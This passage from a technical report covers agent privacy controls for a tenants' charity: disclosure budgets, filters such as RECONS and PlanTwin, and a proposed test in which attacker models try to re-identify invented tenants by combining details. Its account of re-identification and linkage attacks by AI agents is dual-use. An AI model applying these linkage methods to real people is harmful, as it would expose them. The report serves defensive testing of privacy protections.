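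3. **Give a partial answer where one will do.** If the user needs a total, a comparison of groups or only some of the facts, the agent supplies that and declines to link records or name anyone.
4. **Ask for a purpose when the task needs an identity or a revealing combination.** The agent checks the reply against something the user cannot simply type in, such as a staff role, a case assignment or a record of consent.
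5. **Refuse only the step that fails the check.** The agent finishes the rest of the task and words the refusal the same way every time.

For the letter to the landlord, the second check is enough. The assistant gives the inspection date, writes "works at night" and leaves out the rest, rather than deleting every detail or refusing the task.

If a manager asks how many tenants have complained about building noise, the third check applies and the assistant gives a number. If a volunteer asks about a tenant's health, the fixed list applies and the assistant declines without looking it up. If a caseworker from another team asks who PERSON_1 is, the assistant asks why and checks whether the charity has assigned that caseworker to the complaint.

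Some evidence supports partial answers. GPT-5's results on named-person requests show that a model can usually decline to make a link and still finish the work. The evidence for vague replies is thinner. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, agents in shared-history voting could vote to answer, block or give a general answer, but the results do not show separately how well general answers worked. Xiao and colleagues also found that vague answers invite follow-up questions. The charity should therefore settle the level of detail beforehand, so that a volunteer who asks what kind of night work the tenant does gets "night worker" again.

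None of these experiments tested asking for a purpose, and a stated purpose proves little by itself. The InferLink request about a named customer gave a respectable reason, suspected fraud, and without the privacy instruction the models found the customer in 72% to 98% of cases. The fourth check therefore relies on a record outside the conversation. It also does little harm to honest users who are wrongly suspected. In the calculation for 1,000 requests, reasoning about intent stopped about 6 more harmful requests but also stopped about 129 ordinary ones. If the agents had instead asked all 135 users for a case number, most of the 129 would have lost a minute and still received their answer.

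The safety of the partial answers in the third check depends on how well the agent knows what the recipient already has. A volunteer might ask on Monday which complaints come from night workers, and on Thursday which tenants need an inspection moved because of an evening rehearsal. An agent that judges each question separately would probably answer both, and the volunteer could combine the answers.

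## Controls that track disclosure across a session

To stop the volunteer from combining Monday's answer with Thursday's, a filter must record earlier answers and check each new one against them. Each entry must include the detail disclosed, the person it concerns and the recipient. If the record left out the person, the filter would combine facts about different tenants. If it left out the recipient, the filter might withhold the tenant's working hours from a volunteer because a caseworker had already read them.

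Shared-history voting and the training penalty for web searches both used part of such a record, but neither kept a running total for each person.

### Adding up privacy losses

Differential privacy, the source of the calibrated noise described earlier, includes a rule for keeping such a total. An answer from a database can be at most e^ε times as likely with a particular person's record in the data as without it. Under the basic composition rule, the ε values of separate answers add up. If the charity's funder asks 20 questions about tenants' health and the software adds noise at ε = 0.5 to each answer, the total is 20 × 0.5 = 10.

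One answer at ε = 0.5 can change the odds that a count includes the tenant by a factor of at most 1.65, so someone who started at 50% could become at most 62% sure either way. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000 and the ceiling is 99.995%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection.

The sum is also a worst case that rarely happens. Suppose the funder could ask 20 times whether one tenant is ill, and the software gave the true answer 62% of the time, the most that ε = 0.5 allows, and the opposite answer otherwise. The majority of the 20 answers would be right about 86% of the time, but all 20 would be right only about once in 13,000 such series. A low limit on the sum therefore cuts users off after little has leaked, while a high limit guarantees almost no privacy.

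Lahjouji and Colaco describe an alternative in which the analyst sets the required accuracy and the software uses the smallest ε that achieves it. This works for counts reported to a funder, but not for a letter to the landlord, which needs the exact inspection date.

### Protecting each fact once

The funder can learn more by repeating a question because the software adds fresh noise each time, and the errors average out. Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* that ordinary work causes the same problem. An agent that sends a patient's blood sugar to two services, with fresh noise each time, uses 2ε of the privacy budget. An agent that sends a patient's weight and then their body mass index reveals two noisy views of the weight. When a formula's result changes steeply with its inputs, the second view can reveal far more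 than its ε suggests, by a factor of over 100 for some common medical formulas.

RootGuard adds noise to each underlying value once, before the conversation begins, and stores the result, so a service that requests a value 16 times gets the same number each time. It calculates everything else from the stored values. By the post-processing theorem, no calculation on a noisy value can reveal more about the original than the noisy value itself does.

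The researchers tested this with eight diagnostic formulas and data from a US health survey. When the agent added fresh noise to every answer, the error in an attacker's estimates fell from 21.8% after one request to 6.2% after 16, close to the fourfold improvement that averaging predicts. With RootGuard, the extra requests did not help the attacker. In a separate comparison at the same total budget, RootGuard's medical results had an average error of 7.8%, compared with 20.3% for fresh noise.

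These two advantages don't fully apply at the same time. RootGuard achieved its accuracy by using two to three times as much ε, on average, on each underlying value, which also leaves less noise to hinder an attacker. The attack test held the noise per value equal. A user who chooses the more accurate setting therefore has weaker protection from the first request, though the protection doesn't weaken further after that.

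The charity's details are mostly words, but the charity can still protect each one once. It could replace "hospital nurse on permanent nights" with "night worker" before the assistant starts, and have the assistant draw every answer from that version. A volunteer who rephrased a question five times would learn nothing more. The post-processing theorem covers only answers calculated from the protected version, so the assistant must not be able to reopen the original notes. Anshumaan and colleagues also assume that a detector finds every sensitive value, but real detectors miss some.

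### A budget for each person

A developer can also keep a running total without adding noise, by measuring in bits how much each detail narrows the search. Suppose the charity wants at least 100 residents to fit whatever a volunteer learns about a tenant. Narrowing the city to 100 people takes 12.3 bits, so the filter uses that as its limit. The tenant's job uses 11.0 bits and can go out in full. That leaves 1.3 bits, too few for the recent arrival or the orchestra, so the filter withholds both. Without a record of earlier disclosures, the limit was about 6 bits per result, which ruled out the job.

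The record also lets the filter measure how much identifying information a detail adds when it overlaps with earlier ones. If the local hospitals recruit abroad, learning that a person arrived recently adds less for a volunteer who already knows that person's job.

The order of the questions matters, though. If the volunteer learns about the orchestra first, which reveals 6.6 bits, the filter can no longer release the job within the budget. The charity could reserve part of the budget for details that the task needs, or release only vague versions. "Night worker", "new to the city" and "has a weekly evening commitment" together reveal 9.6 bits, so the filter could release all three in any order.

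Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, built a budget of this kind to protect a company's files from a cloud model that plans work on them. A program on the company's own machines reduces each file to a short record with a fixed set of fields, such as its type and its role, and the planner receives only these records. Each field is worth a set number of points, such as 0.5 for the file type, 2 for the role and 3 for each link to another file. The program adds up the points for the fields it has revealed about each file and refuses any request that would take the total over that file's limit. Sending the same field again adds nothing to the total.

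To find out whether such limits were needed, the researchers switched them off and had a simulated attacker match a record to one of 15 files. Guessing at random, the attacker was right 6.6% of the time. Knowing the file type raised this to 33.5%, adding the role raised it to 78.6%, and using all four fields raised it to 94.1%. The nurse's details combine in the same way. These results are evidence that a limit is needed, but they don't show that the researchers' limit is tight enough, because the researchers ran this attack only without limits.

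They did test how the limits affected plan quality. When the totals carried over through 58 tasks, the program used up the budgets and excluded eight files entirely. Average plan quality fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On coding tasks, which often returned to the same files, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520. The charity will probably see a similar pattern, with little effect on most tenants and a large effect on the few whose cases are long and complicated.

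The weights assigned to fields are judgments, and some are too low to meet the assumption in the paper's own proof. Yu and colleagues prove limits on what an observer can learn from the total, assuming that each field's weight is at least the natural logarithm of the number of values it can take. The file type has six possible values, which requires a weight of about 1.8, but the prototype assigns it 0.5. Even a field with two possible values would require 0.69. The proof therefore does not cover the default settings.

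PlanTwin also keeps its totals by file rather than by person. If the charity did this, it would give the case notes, the calendar and the email a full allowance each, and the assistant could reveal one detail about the tenant from each. The charity would have to link all three to the tenant before it could add up the disclosures.

### Deciding by recipient

PlanTwin protects files from a single recipient, the cloud planner. When several agents share the work, one may need a fact that the next should not receive. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested the bluntest response, which is to strip shared memory and messages between agents of every protected value that the task does not require. In 120 scenarios, this cut leakage in those places from 31.5% to 2.4%. In another of their tests, filtering only the final answer left internal leakage unchanged.

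Redaction also lowered the share of tasks the agents completed from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed facts that the filter had removed. The true loss could plausibly be 1 to 8 percentage points. In another 50 scenarios, the researchers banned all sharing of sensitive data, and the success rate dropped to between 35% and 65%. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* cites this as a loss of 30 to 65 points, but the original figure is the success rate under the ban.

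*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* is mainly about who receives a value. Its researchers ran 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios with different numbers of agents and different arrangements of who talks to whom. The share of scenarios with a leak stayed between 61% and 63%. However, when they replaced the original two agents with a hierarchy of seven, a protected value reached one of the added agents in about half of the scenarios. Their filter, RECONS, therefore checks the recipient of each value in three steps:

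1. **Detect.** RECONS searches each message with patterns and named-entity recognisers, then uses a language model to find facts with no fixed form, such as a pending lawsuit.
2. **Decide.** It checks whether the agent about to receive a value has permission to see that field. If so, the value passes unchanged.
3. **Transform.** Otherwise, it encrypts an identity number into another string of the same format, replaces a name with a consistent pseudonym, or rewrites descriptive text. If a language model still finds the secret in the text after three rewrites, RECONS deletes it.

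The researchers fixed all the settings on 80 scenarios and measured the results on the other 405.

| Filter | Forbidden disclosures that remained | Permitted disclosures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with a list of permitted fields, ignoring the recipient | 29.8% | 100% |

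RECONS removed nearly as much as blanket redaction and kept far more of what the agents were allowed to share. Most of that advantage comes from simply having a list of permitted fields. The filter in the last row used such a list without checking the recipient, and it kept every permitted disclosure while leaving only about half a percentage point more forbidden ones. The second column is weak evidence because all 303 permitted disclosures came from 10 scenarios. Its first entry is also hard to explain, since permitted facts should survive when there is no filter.

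Of the 10,116 forbidden disclosures that RECONS let through, 95.5% were values its detector never found, and no rule about recipients can help with those. RECONS did worst on descriptive facts, such as the nurse's details, letting through 55.7% of them compared with 17.6% of names, addresses and similar values. Most of the other 4.5% got through because RECONS could not identify a recipient. Only messages between agents and reads from shared memory have a recipient on record, so search queries and tool calls do not.

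Checking the immediate recipient also does not cover what that recipient passes on. The researchers tried blocking any value that could reach an unauthorised agent later, but in a trial this blocked 14 of 17 permitted disclosures, so they dropped the rule. A better rule would need a record of what each agent had actually forwarded.

RECONS checks each value separately and does not track what it has already disclosed. If the charity allowed its volunteers to see job, date of arrival and hobbies, RECONS would pass all three details about the tenant to the same volunteer.

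### When the first disclosure happens

RECONS examined whether most disclosures came early in a session, which would let a developer concentrate on the first few messages. In 970 runs of up to 20 turns, it recorded when a protected value first appeared in a message, log, file or final answer.

| Turns | First disclosures | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2–3 | 188 | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 8 |
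| 6–10 | 19 | 3.8 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 6.9 |

Two-thirds of the 311 first disclosures came by the third turn, so a filter that stopped checking after that turn would miss a third of them. More than a fifth came in the last ten turns, where the rate rose slightly, although the paper concludes that later turns add little.

The timing also depends on the test script, in which the researchers set the kind of turn that followed each turn. About 85% of first disclosures came when one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, so the figures largely reflect when the script first included such a question.

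More importantly, the test tracked only one protected value in each run. Once that value had appeared, there was nothing left to disclose, so the test could not detect details about one person accumulating. It would probably count the nurse's case as no disclosure, because a list of protected values would not normally include a job or a hobby. The detail that completes the identification might also appear only late in the session.

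The researchers checked about 179,000 messages and combinations of sources for withheld values that could be worked out from other evidence, and confirmed no such case. But many of the protected values were account numbers and similar identifiers that a program had made up, which can't be inferred from other facts. In TOP-Bench, where each secret could be inferred from other facts, agents usually revealed it. Neither result measures how often an agent could name the person.

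### Keeping only the result

An agent that keeps less information from each step has less to combine later. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) begins with the example of a user who asks whether they have a meeting reminder. The user needs only a yes or no, but the agent has to read a notification that contains a sender, a time, an office and a phone number. Agents often copy these details into their notes, where later steps can use them.

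Purpose IR is a program that limits what an agent can carry from source material into its notes. A small language model reads only the user's request and suggests what information the task needs. Ordinary software turns the suggestion into a fixed plan that lists the facts to look up, how to combine them and which results the agent may keep. Only the first steps of the plan can use the source material. Later steps use the results of the first steps, and only the final results enter the agent's notes. The researchers prove that if two notifications produce the same results in the first steps, they leave the same facts in the notes, whatever else they contain.

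In 1,200 test cases, Purpose IR protected privacy in 99.6% and completed the task in 83.3%. It did both in 83.3%, compared with 55.8% for the best alternative with strong privacy. But the proof holds only for the plan as written. If the small model misinterprets the request, the software will keep the wrong facts.

For the charity, a request for the new inspection date would put the date in the assistant's notes, but not the rehearsal that caused the change. This would prevent much of the accumulation in the original example. A volunteer could still combine the answers to separate requests, since each request authorises its own answer, so the charity would also need a running total of disclosures.

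### Other sessions, other accounts and outside sources

Most of these controls start over in each session. RootGuard draws its noise before the conversation begins, so a service that could start 16 conversations would get 16 different noisy versions of the same value unless the agent reused the stored ones. PlanTwin gives files new random labels in each session, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual combination of fields can still link a file across sessions. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* does not cover attackers who compare sessions or recipients who pool what they know.

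An agent's memory can carry data from one user's session into another's. In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found only one kind of control, information-flow control, that addresses both combined details and inference across sessions. It attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on to anything made from that data, and checks the label before the data moves. The charity could label the calendar entry "caseworkers only", and a note that the assistant wrote from it a week later would have the same restriction.

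To total disclosures across sessions, the charity would also need a permanent record of what it had revealed about each tenant. If that record contained the actual details, it would be the profile that redaction was meant to prevent. The charity could instead store only the category of each detail and the number of bits it revealed, such as "occupation, vague version, 4.3 bits, given to a volunteer". That record would still need a link to the real tenant, because PERSON_1 may refer to somebody else next week.

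Disclosure is harder to control across several accounts. If each volunteer has a separate disclosure allowance, two volunteers can each ask for half of the details and compare answers. If all volunteers share one allowance, the first to ask uses it up, and a later refusal reveals that someone else has asked about that tenant. Giving every volunteer the same fixed description avoids both problems, since pooling identical answers adds no information.

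The charity's record of its own disclosures does not include what people learn elsewhere. A volunteer who plays in the same orchestra already knows that detail, but the filter would wrongly start their total at zero. Starting it at 6.6 bits would leave 5.7, enough to disclose "night worker" but not "new to the city" as well. To apply the higher starting total to the right people, the charity would have to know which of its volunteers play in an orchestra. If an outsider has obtained a summary, the charity cannot know whom to ask.

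## How to test a whole pipeline for re-identification

The charity cannot find out what every volunteer, landlord or stranger already knows about its tenants. In a test, it can decide what outsiders know by inventing the tenants, their city and everything published about them. The design proposed below takes most of its parts from published tests, but none of those tests combined them.

The unit of this test is one person in one session, whereas detector tests count spans of text. The session fails if a reader with access to a defined part of it can name that person, whether from a missed name or from a combination of hobbies and working hours.

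### An invented city

A program first writes a register of 500,000 invented residents with jobs, working hours, years of arrival and hobbies. The proportions should resemble those of a real city, and so should the correlations, since assuming that hospitals recruit abroad greatly changed the estimates for the nurse. The program then picks 300 residents as tenants and writes their case notes, calendar entries and emails. It also writes the web pages that the agent can search, such as orchestra programmes and hospital newsletters that name some of the residents. The agent can reach nothing else, and the pages never change. Gurung and colleagues also used a fixed collection of web pages, so that the documents they had used to write questions would still be there when an agent looked for them.

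Each tenant must be identifiable from a known combination of details but not from any single source. For TOP-Bench, Qiao and colleagues had models judge whether a clue was enough by itself, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with 94% of those judgments. With a register, a program can count the matching residents. The nurse's three details are in three different sources. The job alone fits 250 residents, the orchestra 5,000 and the recent arrival 10,000, but only one resident fits all three. The team might require that each source alone leave at least 100 candidates, and discard any tenant who fails this test. It should expect to discard many. Gurung and colleagues drafted 2,784 chains of questions and kept 1,001 after a model-assisted check and a human review.

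Two additions make the test less likely to overstate the attacker's ability. InferLink has no near-duplicates, which Ko and colleagues acknowledge makes linkage easier, so the register should contain lookalikes, such as a second night-shift nurse who joined the same orchestra ten years ago. The test should also include cases with no correct match. For each tenant, the program makes a second copy of the web that omits the pages naming the tenant but keeps the lookalike's pages. The attacker should give no name for that copy, and any name it gives is a false accusation. Lermen and colleagues included people without a match in one of their Reddit tests for the same reason.

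### Five versions of the pipeline

The team runs every tenant's case through five versions of the pipeline:

1. **No redaction.** The agent and the observers receive the original text.
2. **Real filter.** The charity's own per-step filter runs on each input, tool result and message.
3. **Perfect filter.** A program removes every direct identifier, using its own list of where it put them.
4. **Session control.** The perfect filter runs, and a record of earlier disclosures limits what the agent may add for each tenant and recipient.
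5. **Refusal.** The perfect filter runs, and the agent must decline any request that it judges could single somebody out.

The perfect filter needs a complete list of identifiers, which is possible only because the tenants are invented. Nobody had such a list for the Houston cancer notes, because annotators overlooked real identifiers. To keep its list complete, the program can have a language model write the notes with blanks for the names, then fill in the names itself. Otherwise the model may add a nickname that is not on the list.

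Suppose the results came out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Tenants correctly named, of 300 |
|---|---|
| No redaction | 294 |
| Real filter | 165 |
| Perfect filter | 120 |
| Session control | 30 |
| Refusal | 12 |

With the charity's filter in place, the attacker identified 165 tenants. A perfect detector would have protected only 45 of them, because the attacker could still have identified the other 120 by combining details that no name filter removes. Those 120 may include tenants whose names the filter missed, since perfect detection would not have protected them either. A charity with these results should spend money on session control before buying a better detector. If a perfect detector had instead cut the number to 10, the charity should improve its detector first.

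Session control and refusal are both tested on perfectly filtered text, so any difference from the perfect filter's results comes from the control alone. This also makes them look better than they would in use. Before deploying either one, the team should test it again on top of the real filter.

The team also needs a baseline in which the attacker has the web pages but no session. In this baseline, the attacker should identify almost nobody. If it identifies more people than that, the pages alone are revealing who the tenants are, perhaps because only tenants have pages.

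### Sources, requests and observers

Each tenant's details should be spread over two to five sources, with the same number of tenants at each source count, as in TOP-Bench. Leakage there rose with the number of sources, and the charity needs to know whether re-identification does too.

Testers should also vary the wording of the request, as InferLink does. The charity could ask for a letter to the landlord, then for any tenant who also appears on the orchestra's website, then for one named player's complaint. Testers should also report results separately for each kind of detail. When an InferLink request named a person, GPT-5 made the link in 95% of cases that depended on personal traits and habits but 65% of those that depended on places and times. Reporting only the 85% average would hide that difference.

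An attacker model then receives only what one kind of observer could see. A volunteer sees the final answer, a search provider sees the outgoing queries, and the model company sees the whole session. The attacker's instructions also affect the result. Gurung and colleagues note that asking the observer set questions about private documents slightly overstates the leakage, because the questions can reveal connections the observer might have missed. Similarly, an attacker can more easily pick a tenant from a list of ten than come up with the name. The test should also record whether the agent itself names the tenant at any point in its work, as InferLink does.

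Finally, every session needs a harmless version with the same request, in which the tenant is an office worker who goes to a gym, a description that fits thousands of residents. A refusal in that version is unnecessary because the details don't identify the tenant.

Testing every combination would be expensive. For one request and one observer, 300 tenants and five versions make 1,500 sessions, and attacking each session with both copies of the web makes 3,000 attacks. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, those attacks would cost $3,000 to $12,000. Using three requests and three observers would multiply that cost by nine. A small team could start with the ordinary request and the observer it worries about most.

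### What to measure

In the formulas below, N is the number of tenants whose pages the attacker can find, and N₀ is the number of runs in which the program has removed those pages.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Linkage success | correct names ÷ N |
| Recall at precision P | largest value of (correct names ÷ N) at any confidence threshold where (correct names ÷ all names given) ≥ P |
| Anonymity-set size after step t | number of residents who fit every detail disclosed in steps 1 to t |
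| Wrong identifications | M = wrong names ÷ N, and F = names given ÷ N₀ |
| Task completion | tasks completed ÷ tasks set |
| Needless refusals | harmless tasks refused ÷ harmless tasks set |

Linkage success alone rewards an attacker that always guesses. Recall at a fixed precision corrects for this, as long as the team chooses the threshold on one group of tenants and applies it to another. Lermen and colleagues built two separate Reddit datasets so that they could tune their attack on one and report results from the other. The test must also be large enough to support the chosen precision. To show with 95% confidence that precision is at least 90%, an attacker must give 29 names without an error. Showing 99% at the same confidence takes 299.

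M and F should stay separate because a single error rate would apply only to the test's own mix of findable and unfindable people. The precision formula given earlier combines M and F for any share of findable people, so a charity that thinks only one tenant in ten has left any trace online can work out how often an accusation would be right.

The size of the anonymity set does not depend on how good the attacker is. For the nurse, it might shrink like this:

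| After the agent has read | Perfect filter | Session control with vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Case notes | 250 | 25,000 |
| Calendar | 3 | 6,250 |
| Email | 1 | 625 |

With the perfect filter, the protection fails at the calendar, and the table shows this even if no attacker in the test finds the orchestra's website. A better attacker might find it next year. But the count covers only the planted details, so it misses anything else that could identify a writer, such as an unusual turn of phrase.

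### When one score hides a failure

Qiao and colleagues summarise their results with an H-score, the harmonic mean of the completion rate C and the share of answers that do not leak, 1 − L:

H = 2C(1 − L) / (C + 1 − L)

With 98.0% completion and 88.6% leakage, H, the harmonic mean of the completion rate and the no-leak rate, is 2 × 0.980 × 0.114 / (0.980 + 0.114), or 20.4%. The low score indicates a problem, but an agent that completed 11.4% of its tasks and leaked in 2.0% would score the same. The first agent is a danger to tenants and needs to leak less, while the second is merely useless and needs to complete more tasks.

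A middling H score can hide frequent leaks. A hypothetical agent that completes half its tasks, leaks in every one of those, and refuses the rest has a completion rate of 50% and a leakage rate of 50%. Its H is therefore 50%, well over twice the TOP-Bench average, although it never completes a task safely. Qiao and colleagues' training method raised H from 35.5% to 51.7% on their second set of cases, but 64.8% of answers still leaked. One remedy is to report the share of tasks that an agent completes without leaking, alongside the separate completion and leakage rates. That share must lie between 9.4% and 11.4% in TOP-Bench, and it is zero for the hypothetical agent.

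### How many people to invent

A test that finds no re-identifications does not show that the risk is zero. One attacker identified none of the 53 people in the AURA transcripts, but the true rate could still have been as high as 5.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of 53 failures in a row is (1 − 0.055)^53, or about 5%, and the chance is smaller at any higher rate. The 6.7% quoted earlier comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious. Li and colleagues also calculated an interval by resampling the 53 outcomes. Because every outcome was zero, this interval ran from 0% to 0%, and they warn against reading it as certainty.

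| Rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | People needed if the attacker names none | People needed if the attacker names one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If the attacker re-identifies none of the 300 tenants in this design, the sample is just large enough to rule out a re-identification rate of 1% or higher. The same result for any quarter of them, such as the 75 whose details come from five sources, rules out only rates of about 4% or higher.

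An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 5.5% chance of success, ten attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.945^10, or 43%. But a rate of 5.5% could also mean that the attacker always finds one tenant in 18 and never finds the others, so repetition adds nothing. The team can't tell which is true from one attempt per tenant. Li and colleagues repeated attacks on 17 transcripts with each of three models, and the outcome changed in only 3 of 51 same-day comparisons. This suggests that success depends mostly on the person rather than on chance, though 17 is a small number. The team should make several attempts on each tenant and report both the share found at least once and the share found on a typical attempt. Repetition also produces more wrong names, and the attacker, unlike the team, has no list to check them against.

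Repeated attempts on the same person do not enlarge the sample. Three attempts on each of 300 tenants produce 900 runs, but the confidence interval has to use a sample size of 300. Similarly, InferLink's 180 cases came from 60 pairs of tables, so its sample size is 60.

Using the same tenants in all five versions makes comparisons much more sensitive. Suppose session control lowers the share of tenants identified from 40% to 30%. With different tenants in each version, the team would need about 350 per version for an 80% chance of detecting this. With the same tenants, it would need about 110, assuming that 2% of all tenants are identified under session control but not under the perfect filter.

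### Attackers and judges

A defence tuned against one attacker may work only against that attacker, so some attacking models should play no part in development, as with the AURA versions built on Qwen models. Li and colleagues used three attackers, and none was strongest throughout. GPT-5.4-mini identified at least as many people as the other two on every treatment that did not rely on random noise, but GPT-5.1 did better on several noisy versions. The safest figure to report is therefore the number of tenants named by at least one attacker. In one AURA version, the three attackers found 2, 7 and 2 of the 53 people, so together they could have found between 7 and 11 different people. At least one attacker should also know how the defence works, since a real one could read the charity's documentation.

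The attacking model may already know the answer from its training data. Some models in Wen and Li's test named people without searching. Lermen and colleagues could not rule out that models had memorised posts from Hacker News and Reddit, though they point out that more reasoning improved the results, which memory alone would not explain. Invented residents avoid this problem in the first round, but later models may train on them if the team publishes them, so each round needs new residents from the same program. The baseline without a session will detect memorised residents as well as careless web pages.

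If the attacker has to return a name, a program can score it by looking it up in the register. Li and colleagues counted a success if any of the attacker's proposed candidates was right, which suits a cautious privacy test but would inflate recall if the attacker could submit a long list. Deciding whether a letter is complete or implies an illness requires a judge, usually another language model. The judge should be given the answer and the facts to look for, but not the attacker's reasoning, which might bias the verdict. It also should not have helped write the cases. GPT-5.5 helped write the TOP-Bench cases and also made the final decisions on completion and leakage, so any blind spot would affect both.

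Human checks on a judge are less informative than they look when nearly all the answers are the same. Reviewers agreed with 90.3% of the TOP-Bench judges' decisions on completion and leakage, but a judge that called every answer a leak would have matched 88.6% of the final leakage labels. In Li and colleagues' validation, two experts gave the same label to 91 of 105 sampled facts (87%), but one marked 15 facts as negative and the other marked only one of those 15. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.11 on these counts, so the experts agreed little more than they would have by chance. (Li and colleagues report 0.845 on another statistic, which is less affected by lopsided labels.) The charity's reviewers should check equal numbers of leaks and non-leaks and report their agreement on each.

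Judges also err in a consistent direction. Li and colleagues found a rewritten passage that still said a participant used AI for brainstorming, but the judge marked that fact as lost because the passage didn't meet a broader definition of collaboration. A judge that repeatedly made this error in a privacy test would miss real leaks.

### Real people and the live web

A frozen web is smaller and tidier than the real one, so some testing on live search is worthwhile. Invented tenants are unsuitable for this because an agent searching the real web for an invented night-shift nurse may find a real one, and the test would then produce a false accusation against a living person.

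Volunteers can take the tenants' place, as in the Swiss study of location records. Each would agree to the search and confirm or correct the result, which none of the people in the AURA transcripts did. There will be few volunteers, and they may differ from tenants in how much they have put online. Live results are also hard to explain. Lermen and colleagues could not separate their agent's contribution from the search engine's, and a page that one result depends on may disappear before the next run. The live test is therefore best used to check whether the frozen web makes attacks unrealistically hard or easy, and the five versions are better compared on the frozen web.

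The published studies also followed limits that a charity could copy. Lermen and colleagues did not try to unmask any truly pseudonymous account on Hacker News or Reddit, and they released neither their attack code nor their datasets. Ko and colleagues worked under an ethics board's approval and published no identities, identifying details or evidence that would let a reader repeat a match. A test harness can be used for real attacks, and its logs from a live run contain information about real people, so the charity should restrict access to both. It should also delete the live logs once it has counted the results, and decide before the test whom it will tell if a volunteer turns out to be easy to find.

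### What EU law asks

Whether a test result is good enough is partly a legal question, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if somebody could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". In 2014, EU regulators published three criteria for judging this: singling out, linkability and inference. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) revised them in a draft of July 2026, which will replace the 2014 opinion once it is final, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the deadline for comments. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* matches the draft's names for the criteria to the old ones, and each criterion has a counterpart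 in the test.

| Criterion in the 2026 draft | Requirement | Evidence from the test |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation (formerly singling out) | No unique combination of values belongs to one person | Anonymity-set size |
| No Linkage | Nobody can link the data to other data about the same person | Linkage success, and recall at fixed precision |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person | Share of sessions that reveal a planted private fact |

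Data that meets all three is safely anonymous under the draft, while data that fails any of them needs further analysis. The charity's logs will almost certainly fail on record isolation, which concerns uniqueness within the data itself, because detailed complaints are nearly always unique. The test therefore counts matches across the whole city to check whether an isolated record singles out a person.

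The last row requires an extra step, since linkage success doesn't measure inference. The program gives each tenant a private fact, such as an illness, that can be inferred only by combining sources. An attacker who guesses it might be relying on general knowledge. The EDPB suggests comparing the result with one obtained from data that leaves out that person's records. If the attacker still reaches the same conclusion, the inference did not come from the tenant's data.

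The phrase "means reasonably likely" excludes means that are impossible, that the law effectively prevents, or that take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Attacks that cost a few dollars each weaken any argument that the cost is disproportionate. In one of the EDPB's examples, a business partner lacks the skill to re-identify people but could easily hire someone who has it, so the technique counts as available to that partner. By the same reasoning, an agent's abilities count as available to a landlord who can pay for one. The EDPB also cautions against relying on an observer's lack of motive. It treats contracts only as a supplement to technical protection, so a volunteer's signed promise not to look anyone up does not excuse a failed test.

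The test reports a separate result for each observer because the same data can be legally personal for one observer and not for another. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed this in September 2025 in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) traces the dispute to the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. While deciding whether to compensate shareholders and creditors, the SRB collected their comments and sent some to an outside firm, with codes in place of names. The court held that such data is not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person", as quoted in A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*. If the recipient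 has no realistic means of identifying anyone, the data may be anonymous for that recipient.

The charity must still tell tenants where their complaints go, even if the recipient could never identify them. The court also held that the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on the SRB's own position when it collected the data, and the SRB knew who those people were. The EDPB adds that if a recipient is likely to pass data on to someone who can identify the people in it, the data is personal for the recipient as well. Testing whether the volunteers can identify tenants is therefore not enough if they forward summaries to a neighbour in the orchestra who could recognise them.

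The EU's legal definition of personal data nearly changed in 2026, and still may. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, included a new definition based on the Commission's own reading of the ruling. The EDPB and the EDPS adopted a joint opinion on 10 February that expressed marked unease about this, according to the National Law Review. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the Commission's approach in a document dated 20 February. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymised data, and that three-way talks between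 the EU institutions will follow. For now, the charity should test against the existing definition.

### A pass mark and a date for the next test

The EDPB draft requires the likelihood of identification to be "insignificant in reality" and attaches no number to this. The charity has to choose one, and could start with these for each observer:

- No tenant's anonymity set falls below 100.
- No attacker names any of at least 299 tenants.
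- Task completion falls by no more than five percentage points compared with the real filter.
- The agent refuses no more than 5% of harmless tasks.

These thresholds are judgments and give no legal protection by themselves. Even if a test rules out a rate of 1%, nearly 50 of 5,000 tenants could still be identifiable. Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everybody in it, and an average doesn't measure the nurse's individual risk. The team should look at the tenants with the smallest anonymity sets, work out what they have in common, and have the charity handle similar real cases as personal data, separately from the rest. If the charity keeps them together, the whole collection would count as personal data under the draft.

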